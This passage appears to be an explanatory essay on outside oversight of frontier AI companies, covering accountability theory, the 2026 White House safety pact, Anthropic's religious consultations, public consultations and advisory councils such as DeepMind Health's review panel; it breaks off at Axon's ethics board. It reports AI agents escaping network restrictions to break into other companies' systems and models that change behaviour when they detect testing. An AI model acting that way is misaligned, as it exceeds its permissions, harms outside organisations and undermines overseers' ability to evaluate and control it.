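# Moral and public-interest oversight of frontier AI companies by outside bodies, and how it differs from regulation by law

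## What it means to oversee an AI company from outside

Outside oversight of a company is scrutiny of its decisions by people who are neither its managers nor its employees. Government inspectors have legal authority to do this. Moral advisers, advisory councils, trusts, auditors and campaign groups rely instead on the company's consent, a contract or public opinion. Most of them can only advise or publish, but a few can overturn a decision.

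### The companies and their decisions

A frontier AI company trains models that are among the most capable of their time. Fortune (2026) gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples of "frontier labs". All three signed a one-page safety pact at the White House on 29 September 2026, along with Meta, xAI (the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX) and Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips the others train on. Basu (2026) lists all six in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

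Four of these companies' decisions matter most to everyone else. Managers choose what to train, including how capable a system to attempt. They choose whether and when to release a model. They choose which uses to allow. Early in 2026, Anthropic resisted the US government's use of its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of Defense classed the company as a "supply chain risk", as Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* recounts. Managers also choose what values to give a model, such as what it should refuse and whether it may resist a shutdown. Anthropic publishes its rules on this, and Microsoft's AI division released a draft of its own in September 2026 and invited six weeks of public comment.

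Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks how large the danger is depends heavily on developers' choices. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and on how they test them. A model's release attracts the most attention, but Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that potentially hundreds of smaller decisions precede it, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. An overseer who sees only the finished model misses most of these decisions.

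### Why anyone wants outsiders

The usual case for outside oversight starts from the pressure on people inside AI companies, some of whom have made the case themselves. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The companies might all be safer if they all slowed down, but one that slows down alone loses ground to the rest, so each keeps going.

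The trap has already undone at least one promise. Anthropic's safety policy had included a pledge since 2023 not to train or deploy models before adequate safeguards were in place, but on 25 February 2026 the company almost entirely removed it. Its chief scientist, quoted by Just Security, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Financial commitments add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them extending years into the future.

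Even a manager acting in good faith can have a great deal to lose by stopping. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the critic Dave Karpf agreed that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also observed that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

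Shareholders can elect an AI company's directors and customers can take their business elsewhere, but bystanders affected by the company can do neither. For example, between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got round their network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Political theorists call the problem with the bystander's position domination. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit the principle of non-domination, by which nobody should hold an uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. The test is whether those affected can challenge a decision, have someone review it and get it overridden. Amodei (2026) accepts at least part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that society "must have a say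 in how this technology is used".

A serious objection is that outsiders know too little. President Trump made it at the White House signing, saying it was "very hard" for somebody to come and get into such complex models. Rost makes a more worrying version of it, that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour during it, so even an examiner with full access to a model's internals and training records may not be able to predict what the model will do later. This is a good reason to want skilled overseers with deep access, but it doesn't improve the incentives of insiders, who face the same technical problem and have more to gain or lose from the answer.

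Governments are the obvious outside bodies to oversee AI companies, but some people distrust them too. The Just Security essay, by a founding member of the Oversight Board that judges content decisions at Meta, cites Gabon's suspension of Facebook and TikTok as a case of officials drifting into censorship. The essay calls for a "third way", independent of both companies and states. The writer clearly has a stake in this model but is candid about its faults.

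### What accountability requires

Companies and politicians use the word "accountability" loosely, often for any sort of openness. The political scientist Mark Bovens gave it a narrower meaning while studying the institutions of the European Union, and the definition transfers easily to companies. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats it as a relation between an actor, who must answer for some conduct, and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must answer. When the actor is a company, the relation has three steps:

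1. The company informs the forum about its conduct, and explains and justifies it.
2. The forum questions the company and passes judgement.
3. The company may face consequences.

The company must be under some obligation to take part, though the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed. Bovens counts a veto, a ruined reputation or an uncomfortable television appearance as consequences, not only fines. Someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to apply the pressure. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences because without it there is only the "non-committal provision of information", though some scholars consider reporting and debate sufficient.

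This excludes much of what is called accountability. A company that publishes a long safety report has been transparent, but it may not have had to answer anyone's questions. A company that invites comments on a draft code has consulted people, but it did so before acting, and nobody passes judgement on its conduct afterwards.

The White House pact of September 2026 lacks the third step. The six companies agreed to monitor their models, accept outside evaluation and have an independent board committee review their controls. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. There will therefore be information and people to examine it, but Trump called the pact "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House,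 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the parties announced no means of enforcing it. If an auditor finds next spring that a company's controls have failed, the company will owe an explanation, but the parties have announced no penalty for a bad one. The company might be embarrassed, which Bovens would count as a consequence, but only if the finding becomes public.

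The US Food and Drug Administration's control of medical devices that use AI is a contrasting case. Manufacturers submit evidence before sale, advisory committees debate in public, and the agency can order a recall or withdraw its authorisation. Rost applied Bovens's test to six arrangements for governing AI and rated this one "strong" on accountability. Rost stresses that the ratings are one analyst's judgement, but all three steps of the test are easy to see here.

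### Four sources of restraint

Self-governance, meaning the rules and checks a company sets for itself, is the weakest source of restraint. Insiders know the systems and can act within hours, but the company can also change its rules or withdraw its promises on its own, as Anthropic's vanished pledge showed.

Outside oversight without legal force ranges from recommendations, which the company may reject, to binding decisions, which the company has committed itself to carry out. Meta's Oversight Board issues both, since its rulings on individual cases bind Meta and its wider recommendations do not. A company can also write such a commitment into a contract, which a court may then enforce, so "without legal force" means only that no statute (a law passed by a legislature) backs the overseer. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour contracts as an intermediate stage but acknowledge that a contract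 binds only those who sign it, and that a company facing a halt to years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad.

Under co-regulation, private bodies check companies, and the state licenses, requires or backs those bodies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage a qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would publish a review of the company's tests and risk reports, and governments and industry would set standards for evaluators. A United Nations scientific panel lists another version among its options, in which companies buy their oversight from private supervisors that governments license and supervise.

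A law binds every company it covers, whether or not the company agrees. California and New York have both passed laws covering frontier AI developers. But a company can try to shape a law before it passes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, complained that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI replied that it was preparing safeguards that governments did not yet require.

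Bovens distinguishes these arrangements by the kind of accountability they involve. Accountability is vertical when the body a company answers to has formal power to compel an answer, as a court does under statute. It is horizontal when the company answers voluntarily, usually from a sense of moral duty, and most outside oversight of AI companies is of this kind. Diagonal accountability falls between the two. An auditor or inspector has little power of its own but reports to someone who has a lot, and co-regulation, when it succeeds, works this way. Self-governance barely counts as accountability in these terms, because the company answers to itself.

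Actual arrangements mix these categories. Basu reasonably describes the White House pact as formalised self-regulation, but it also brings in outside auditors, and a government task force is pressing the companies on dates.

### Is it true, is it acceptable, is it right?

An overseer may have to answer quite different sorts of question, and competence in one is no guarantee of competence in another.

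Some questions are about whether a claim is true, and answering them is a job for auditors. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and reported three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An auditor with the transcripts and the technical skill could find out whether that count is correct.

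Whether a risk is acceptable is a harder question. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's safety methods, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. Other experts can dispute that figure, but even if everyone agreed on it, or on one a hundred times smaller, no measurement would settle whether a company may expose other people to that danger for the sake of new medicines and faster growth. The answer depends on who bears the risk and who gains, and a panel of engineers has no special standing to give it. The people who would bear the risk, or representatives they have chosen, have a better claim to decide.

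Oversight also involves judging whether an act is right. A surveillance system may work exactly as its maker promised, with little chance of accident, and still be something no company should supply. Technical evidence helps only a little with this judgment, and churches, philosophers and ordinary citizens have as much right to be heard on it as anyone in the industry.

Oversight can mislead when people mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another. An auditor may correctly certify that a company followed its own safety policy, even if that policy tolerates too much danger. Similarly, a moral adviser who never sees the test results must rely on the company's account of the facts, and even well-reasoned advice is of little use if that account is false.

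### The working parts of an overseer

An overseer's title is a poor guide to what it can do, since a "board" may have no powers and an "adviser" may have considerable influence. Examining the parts of the arrangement is more informative.

| Working part | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Which decisions may the overseer examine, and can it open an inquiry unasked? |
| Standard applied | Against what rule does it judge, and who wrote the rule? |
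| Appointment and removal | Who chooses the members, and who can dismiss them? |
| Access to information | What may it see, and what may the company withhold? |
| Power | Can it advise, publish, overturn or stop? |
| Money | Who pays, and can the payer stop after an unwelcome finding? |
| Publication | What may it tell the public, and can the company edit it first? |

The parts of outside oversight depend on one another. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company with access like an employee's. This gives outsiders about as much access to information as any arrangement can. In a paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues welcomed the commitment, then compared the rest of the plan with bank supervision, which Amodei had also used as a model. A bank's supervisor does not depend on the bank's goodwill for its pay, follows known steps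 from asking a question to issuing an order, and can act when it reaches the last step. They found none of this in Anthropic's plan and concluded that no frontier company had yet described who outside the company can stop anything. Three of the paper's authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends, a possible conflict of interest, but a company could refute the conclusion by naming someone who has that power.

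Formal powers also need testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company say whether anyone has ever used its stop authority or tested it under independent observation, and they would accept "we have not yet stopped anything" as an honest reply. They acknowledge that the parts can never be complete. An overseer relies on the company for access, and often for staff who understand what they are looking at, and somebody must also watch the overseer. Their remedy is for the body at the top to publish its own funding, decisions and mistakes.

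## Churches, philosophers and the public as advisers on right and wrong

Moral advisers have less formal power than any other kind of overseer. They can make their case to a company, in private or in public, but the company decides what to do. Yet some people who run frontier AI companies have asked for more such advice, most prominently at the Vatican in spring 2026.

### A request at the Vatican

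On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) about AI. One of the speakers was Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research into the inner workings of AI models. He said that every frontier company, including Anthropic, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). He listed the need to stay commercially viable, the need to stay at the front of research, geopolitics, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He said good intentions would not remove these pressures, so he asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing" and for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

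Olah then asked the Church how the gains from AI can reach the world's poor, what it would look like for people and families to flourish once AI is everywhere, and what these models are. His team keeps finding internal states in them that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". A company could listen to the Church on all three questions and still control every decision about which model to train or release.

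Pope Leo went further, calling abstract appeals to ethics insufficient and demanding "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and a political system that accepts its responsibility, as Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026) report in *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death.'* He urged developers and politicians to slow down. He ruled out leaving irreversible, lethal decisions to AI, and wanted people always to be able to trace who had ordered a strike with AI weapons. He also said a more moral AI would not be enough "if that morality is determined by a few". Frontier companies, including his guest's, settle their models' values in roughly that way today.

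Some critics thought the Vatican had signalled papal approval of Anthropic by inviting Olah. Brian Boyd, who handles relations with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared the invitation to a papal audience for a head of state, which recognises importance without endorsing conduct.

According to Hale (2026), in *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV's AI Encyclical*, a newsletter article about reporting in the New York Times, Olah read an advance copy days before the event and proposed withdrawing because of what Leo had written about AI consciousness. Anthropic then lobbied the pope's advisers, but Leo did not give way. He was in a good position to refuse because Anthropic had not appointed him and could not dismiss him, and he had his own audience. Few of the company's other moral advisers are in that position.

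### Anthropic's private meetings

Olah had begun approaching religious thinkers in the autumn of 2025. Elizabeth Dias of the New York Times interviewed him and 20 of the religious and philosophical thinkers involved for a September 2026 report, which The Salt Lake Tribune republished as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). Anthropic says in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) that scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups took part, but it does not list them. The Cosmos Institute says there were more than a dozen gatherings.

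In late March 2026, about 15 Christian leaders from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business spent two days at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, according to The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026). A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. Anthropic chose the guests fairly informally. Brian Green, director of technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told Scientific American, in *The pope is warning about AI*, that he was invited through a friend of a friend after the company asked for names. Green thought Anthropic's staff had realised that the power of their technology was "outstripping their in-house wisdom".

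In *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026), Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher who leads an AI and ethics initiative at the University of Notre Dame, said that at one meeting Anthropic staff first explained their models in lay terms and the guests then responded. The questions ranged from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. The Cosmos Institute adds stranger questions, such as whether a model threatened with shutdown is a tool about to be switched off or a creature facing death, and whether it could be a child of God. One participant wrote in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026) that the central question was what it means for a human being to flourish.

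Most of these topics concern a model's values and nature, or the kind of society AI might help create. The participants and the company have described much less discussion of decisions about training, release and permitted uses. In later rounds, Anthropic plans to discuss work, institutions and the distribution of power with lawyers, psychologists, writers and civic groups.

Many participants had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research, and the company insisted that key parts of many conversations stay confidential. The Post still described the March gathering within weeks, and several guests have since given interviews under their own names. But an adviser who changed their mind because of an unpublished experiment could not describe it to the public, and other experts could not check it.

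Dias found that the meetings had two purposes: to learn how Anthropic might apply old moral wisdom to its models, and to raise the possibility that AI is conscious. At a dinner in April, Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former computer engineer who wrote a dissertation on machine consciousness, noticed that his hosts spoke of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, as "a conscious being". Many of the people Dias interviewed had arrived sceptical that models might have feelings or awareness, but many left ready to take the question seriously, and at least a few left convinced. Some thought the company seemed quite concerned with protecting Claude.

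An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. These changes of mind are not enough to show capture, since people ought to change their minds when they see good evidence. But Anthropic picked the audience, chose the evidence and restricted what the audience could repeat. To find out whether the converts were right, someone would need to show the same material to experts Anthropic had not invited.

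### What the advice changed

If outside advisers have had an effect, it should be easiest to see in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written description of the values and behaviour it wants from its models. Staff use the document in training, and it overrides the company's other guidance to the model. In the acknowledgements to *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues name 17 outsiders who gave detailed comments. Three of them, Green, Father Brendan McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe, come from the Catholic world. The others include the philosopher Will MacAskill, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain and several researchers who work on the dangers of AI.

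Askell and colleagues write that this advice "improved the document immensely", but they do not say which passages it changed or which suggestions they rejected. The comments came before the 2026 meetings, which by Anthropic's account grew out of them. The March guests came to help refine an existing text. Green recalled that people there listened with interest, but there was also "a question of what do we do with this information".

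A session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation led to an experiment at Anthropic. Participants kept returning to how a mentor can act as a person's external conscience. To see whether a model could use something similar, researchers gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it just before consequential actions, often noting its own conflict of interest. Anthropic reports that rates of misaligned behaviour were markedly lower on several internal tests when the tool was built into Claude's decision process. The researchers do not yet know how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from the pause.

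The idea is promising, and engineers alone might not have had it. But the scholars who inspired it were helping Anthropic build a better product rather than judging anything the company had done, so in that respect the session was closer to consultancy than to oversight.

### Can a company extract morals from a religion?

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, doubts that religions contain what the companies are looking for. He told Fauria that there is a "very conventional way of thinking of religion as a rule book", from which anyone can take the moral principles and leave the rest. That view fits religions built around scripture, mostly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Followers of other religions do not see them mainly as systems of ethics, and even in scriptural religions people live in "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways that depend on ritual, doctrine and relationships.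 A company that collects principles will therefore favour some traditions and distort others.

The historian of religion Tomoko Masuzawa, who wrote *The Invention of World Religions*, points out that before European scholars arrived, the people who practised what is now called Hinduism or Buddhism did not regard it as a clearly bounded tradition. If so, even a count of "more than 15" groups depends partly on categories that Western academics drew up, which is a further reason for caution.

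Paolo Carozza, a law professor and member of Meta's Oversight Board, worries about what happens after moral ideas are collected. A living tradition can absorb outside ideas, but only gradually and on its own terms. He fears that an AI model "mixes it all up, and therefore makes sense of none of it". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. It is hard to see what that could mean for abortion, for example, since neither a tradition that forbids it nor one that permits it holds the position halfway between them.

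The people who attended Anthropic's meetings mostly do not think the rule-book picture fits what they saw. Sullivan was impressed by how rigorously the staff engaged with religion and compared the company to a good college campus. As Green understands it, Anthropic knows it cannot write a rule for every case and wants to learn from religions how people come to have good character. The Berkman Klein Center's *Faith in Anthropic* (2026) quotes DZ Kalman, another participant, who hopes that technologists will come to see religious wisdom as "a portal to humans and the experience of being human".

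The constitution partly supports them. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, for a practical reason. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that does the person no good, the model may learn more broadly that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

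This answers only half of Keane's objection. Anthropic may not want rules, but if character forms through ritual and relationships, a model has neither a congregation nor a childhood in which to form it. Something is lost in the reminder tool, which replaces a mentor who knows someone well with a few lines of text. That loss doesn't matter if Anthropic only wants a model that behaves better, because it can test whether a borrowed idea works, even if the borrowing is unfaithful. But Keane's objection still applies if Anthropic wants to claim that the world's traditions had a real influence on Claude's values.

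### Asking the public

Scholars and clergy differ from most people, and none of them speaks for everyone who uses a chatbot. Three companies have also asked the public for its views.

Anthropic's attempt, called Collective Constitutional AI, dates from 2023, when models were far weaker. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles an AI should follow. They chose a sample that resembled the country in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, kept statements that won agreement across groups of voters who otherwise differed, and reworded them as instructions for training.

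About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with the list Anthropic's staff had written. The public put more weight on impartiality and on making AI accessible to disabled people. Anthropic then trained a small model on each list. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias in nine social categories, such as age and religion. But the company's staff decided what to adopt, and when Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it took one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

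OpenAI published the results of its "collective alignment" work in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from various countries ranked answers to contentious requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found broad agreement. Where the two differed, staff drafted amendments, then adopted some and rejected others, including one on political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI made the final decisions, as Anthropic had, but it told the public what it had rejected and why.

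Microsoft's AI division wrote a draft before consulting the public. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a six-week consultation on 14 September on the draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to keep humans in control of very powerful AI and will guide the company's models from 2027. Anyone could comment, rather than a selected sample of the public, and open calls of this kind tend to attract organisations and enthusiasts. People commenting on a finished draft can object to what is there, but will find it harder to raise subjects the company left out. Microsoft also decides what to do with the comments. Outsiders will be able to compare the draft with the final code to see what changed, but only Microsoft can explain why.

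A representative sample is a better guide to what ordinary people think than a group of theologians, but it also has weaknesses. The Polis voters judged statements of a sentence or so, without days of discussion or a briefing from the engineers. All of them were American, although people use Claude around the world. The researchers also kept only what most groups agreed on, which left out the disputes on which a company most needs moral guidance. For example, nearly everyone wants an AI to be balanced, but people disagree about what a balanced answer on euthanasia would be, so the company's staff still have to decide.

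### How advice can work without power

Advice can influence a company through its own staff. Olah is the best example, because he organised the religious meetings and also drafted much of what the constitution contains on the nature and psychology of the model. A guest who persuades him can therefore reach that text fairly directly. Others on the staff appear to be listening too. A participant in the March meeting told the Post that some senior people became visibly emotional about how events had unfolded and how they might continue, as quoted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude's Spiritual Development*. Some staff did not want to rule out that they were creating a creature to whom they owed a moral duty, while others found that idea unhelpful. An outside argument can strengthen one side of such a disagreement, though it is difficult to prove afterwards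 that it did.

Reputation gives advisers a second source of influence. Green argues that religious thinkers would quickly spot a company that was faking its interest, and that the company would struggle to recover from the backlash. A pope can damage a company's reputation more than most advisers can, and experts in technology and Catholic morality told Winfield and colleagues that the encyclical would probably become a benchmark in debates about AI. But a company can also improve its reputation by meeting with advisers. *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that campaigners for AI regulation were sceptical when Anthropic and OpenAI joined religious groups for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. They fear what is usually called ethics washing, which means using the appearance of ethical scrutiny to gain trust or avoid regulation without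 changing conduct.

Green is confident that Anthropic is sincere. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it is worth trying to find out. She would rather ask whether executives act ethically, whatever they intend, and keep in mind what their business model rewards. Her test seems better because, by Olah's own account, sincere people bend to incentives, so even a sincere company might not follow the advice when it conflicts with revenue.

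Customers can reward a moral stand. The Washington Post notes that downloads of Anthropic's app and paid subscriptions surged after the company refused to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The refusal came months before the encyclical, so Leo's teaching on weapons did not cause it. Still, it shows that doing what moral advisers recommend does not always cost money. The effect is probably strongest when the issue is simple and public, since few customers will hear that a theologian objected to a paragraph in a training document.

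### Where persuasion fails

All of these routes are weaker when the company chooses its advisers. A company can get a friendly panel without picking flatterers, by inviting people who enjoy long conversations with engineers and leaving out those who think it should not be building the technology at all. Advisers can also have ties to the industry. Taylor Black, who directs the AI institute at the Catholic University of America, is a Microsoft executive, which may make him better informed but also gives him an employer in the industry. Churches could reduce the problem by naming their own representatives, as they do for many other bodies.

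Disagreement among advisers gives the company more freedom. Managers would find it awkward to ignore a rabbi, a bishop and a Sikh scholar who all agreed that a practice was wrong, but when advisers disagree, managers can adopt whichever view suits them and truthfully say that they consulted widely. Anthropic wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor", which is a sensible aim for a chatbot that answers questions. It helps less when the company itself must choose a course of action, such as whether to supply a weapon.

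Old institutions also make grave moral mistakes. In *Magnifica humanitas* Leo apologised for the Holy See's part in legitimising slavery and acknowledged that Christians had failed for some 1,800 years to recognise it as evil. Paul Hedges, a scholar of interreligious relations, recounts this in a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He wants religious voices from beyond Christianity in the debate, but he also wants governments themselves to oversee AI platforms, much as they set safety rules for cars and food. Véliz worries that religious language can make people harder to reason with and help leaders to "inspire obedience in followers".

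The most serious weakness is that the company has no duty to answer. In Bovens's terms, Anthropic took the first step towards accountability when it explained itself to its guests, and the guests took part of the second when they questioned it. But nobody passed a judgement that the company had to acknowledge, and it faces no consequence if it does nothing. A company could fix much of this with little effort, and without giving up any power, by publishing the advice it receives, with the advisers' consent, and saying which parts it rejected and why. OpenAI did something close to this with its survey. Inviting the same people back would also help, because they could then ask what became of their advice, as members of a standing council can.

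## Advisory councils appointed by the company

A standing council meets regularly, so its members can follow up on their advice, but the company controls most other things. It writes the council's terms, picks the members and chooses which plans to show them. The members discuss those plans, usually in private, and give an opinion. Managers then decide, and they can ignore the opinion because the company hasn't promised to follow it.

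When OpenAI announced a council on mental health in 2025, it wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions, while OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make". By "accountable" it seems to have meant that it would keep the final say. That is a much weaker sense than Bovens's, since members of such a council can ask questions but have few ways to impose consequences.

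### Designing a council

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five design choices for a company: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions are binding, and its resources. The paper uses "ethics board" broadly, to include committees of employees and bodies with binding powers, so an advisory council is only one of the designs it covers.

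A council's responsibilities can be wide or narrow. It can advise the directors on the largest strategic decisions, such as which research to pursue and which investors to accept, but they can easily ignore its advice. A council that reviews each release can object just before harm would occur, provided its members understand the system. A council can also help with risk assessments, which provides a second check, though Schuett and colleagues warn that staff who rely on it may check less thoroughly themselves. They also suggest that a council could be a contact point for whistleblowers, so that an engineer could report a dangerous flaw to someone outside management without making it public. However, they think a company could easily make things worse by handling this role badly.

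The main choice of legal form is between a council of insiders and one of outsiders. Employees hear about problems early and know whom to ask, but managers can dismiss them. Outsiders have less to fear, and if they belong to a separate legal entity, a contract can oblige the company to follow their decisions. But they take longer to learn how the company works and depend heavily on what managers show them.

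The first appointments matter most, because a bad choice can end a council before it starts work. Directors can make them quickly, while a separate selection committee has more time to look into the candidates. If the council then picks its own new members, the company cannot gradually fill it with friends, though the council may become a clique. A large council can handle more work and include more kinds of people. Members talk more freely in a small council, but one member's conflict of interest matters more there. Famous members get managers' attention and good publicity, but they rarely have much time.

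A council's voting rules matter most when its members disagree. A high threshold for agreement prevents rash advice, but it also means that a divided council gives no advice and the company carries on. If only the company can call a meeting, members may not hear of an emergency until it is over. Binding votes would give a council far more influence, which is why few companies offer them. Meta lets its Oversight Board make binding decisions about individual posts, and Anthropic has given a trust the right to elect some of its directors.

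An advisory council needs both money and information. Unpaid members are hard to accuse of having sold their opinions, but only people with another income can afford to serve for long. Paying members several years in advance makes it harder for the company to punish an unwelcome opinion. Information is usually scarcer than money. Managers' briefings are convenient but may be slanted, even when nobody means to deceive. Members can look for documents and talk to staff themselves, but part-time members may not have time.

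### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

DeepMind, a British AI company that Google bought in 2014, gave its reviewers unusually generous terms. In February 2016 it founded a health division and announced a panel to review it. The first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) names nine members, including the chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, and Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. The panel met four times a year.

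Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had "unfettered access", its own budget and no nondisclosure agreements. Suleyman and King wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (2017) that the company had looked for people "who could be angry and critical". Huppert called the panel a "very unusual and brave arrangement" in its second report (2018), and knew of only one other company with anything similar.

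Serving on the panel was also a lot of work. According to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*, DeepMind budgeted £50,000 for the panel and overspent by £9,315, but none of the money went to paying members. Huppert said working unpaid was unsustainable for some members, and the company agreed to pay each of them £6,157 a year, the rate for a non-executive director in the National Health Service. Jon Baines, who chaired an association of data protection officers, generally approved of the panel's findings but thought the panel should have a data protection specialist.

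Data protection was the project's main problem. DeepMind had been working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, since July 2015, and they deployed Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the transfer of 1.6 million patients' records had broken the law. The reviewers published their first report two days later, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*. The partnership began before the panel existed, so the reviewers could not have advised on it, and only the regulator could make a legal finding about it.

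In June 2018, during their second year, the reviewers told DeepMind Health to be "more transparent about its business model", according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be 'more transparent about business model'* (2018). The company published a reply, as it had the year before. On 13 November, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (2018) that the Streams team would join Google.

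The move ended the panel, which DeepMind thought was too focused on the UK and "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, citing an April 2019 Wall Street Journal story, says Google discussed restructuring the panel but disbanded it. Despite the promise of unfettered access, members had reportedly doubted that they had enough access to information, that their advice carried weight and that DeepMind would stay independent of Google.

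A DeepMind spokeswoman had told Digital Health in 2017 that the company would never link patient data to Google's products or services. Moving the team did not in itself break that promise, but it removed the outsiders best placed to check whether the company kept it. The regulator remained and expected the measures from its audits to stay in place.

### A council that never met

Google had closed another council earlier that April. It had announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in late March 2019, with eight outside members who were to discuss questions such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. They included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Thousands of employees signed a petition against James, mainly over her statements on transgender people and immigration.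 Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, announced on Twitter that he would not serve. Google cancelled the council a little over a week after announcing it, before its first meeting.

The council's history shows how hard it is for a company to choose a panel that everyone will see as legitimate. James's critics thought her views disqualified her from advising on ethics, but a council without conservatives would have had trouble claiming to represent the American public. Google had no selection method to cite, such as nominations from outside bodies, so every appointment looked like Google's endorsement of that person. The council reviewed nothing, so its history shows little about the value of its advice.

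Google DeepMind, the company's merged AI laboratory, later set up internal bodies for such questions. Its Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether projects should go ahead and on what conditions, and a second council deals with extreme risks from very capable systems. Both appear to consist of employees, which makes them a form of self-governance. They probably see much more than the outsiders would have, but they answer to the managers whose projects they review.

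### Axon and the Taser drones

Axon makes Tasers, body cameras and software for police forces. Its ethics board of outside experts held two official meetings a year, with other contact in between. The company paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, supplied staff and helped draft the board's public reports.

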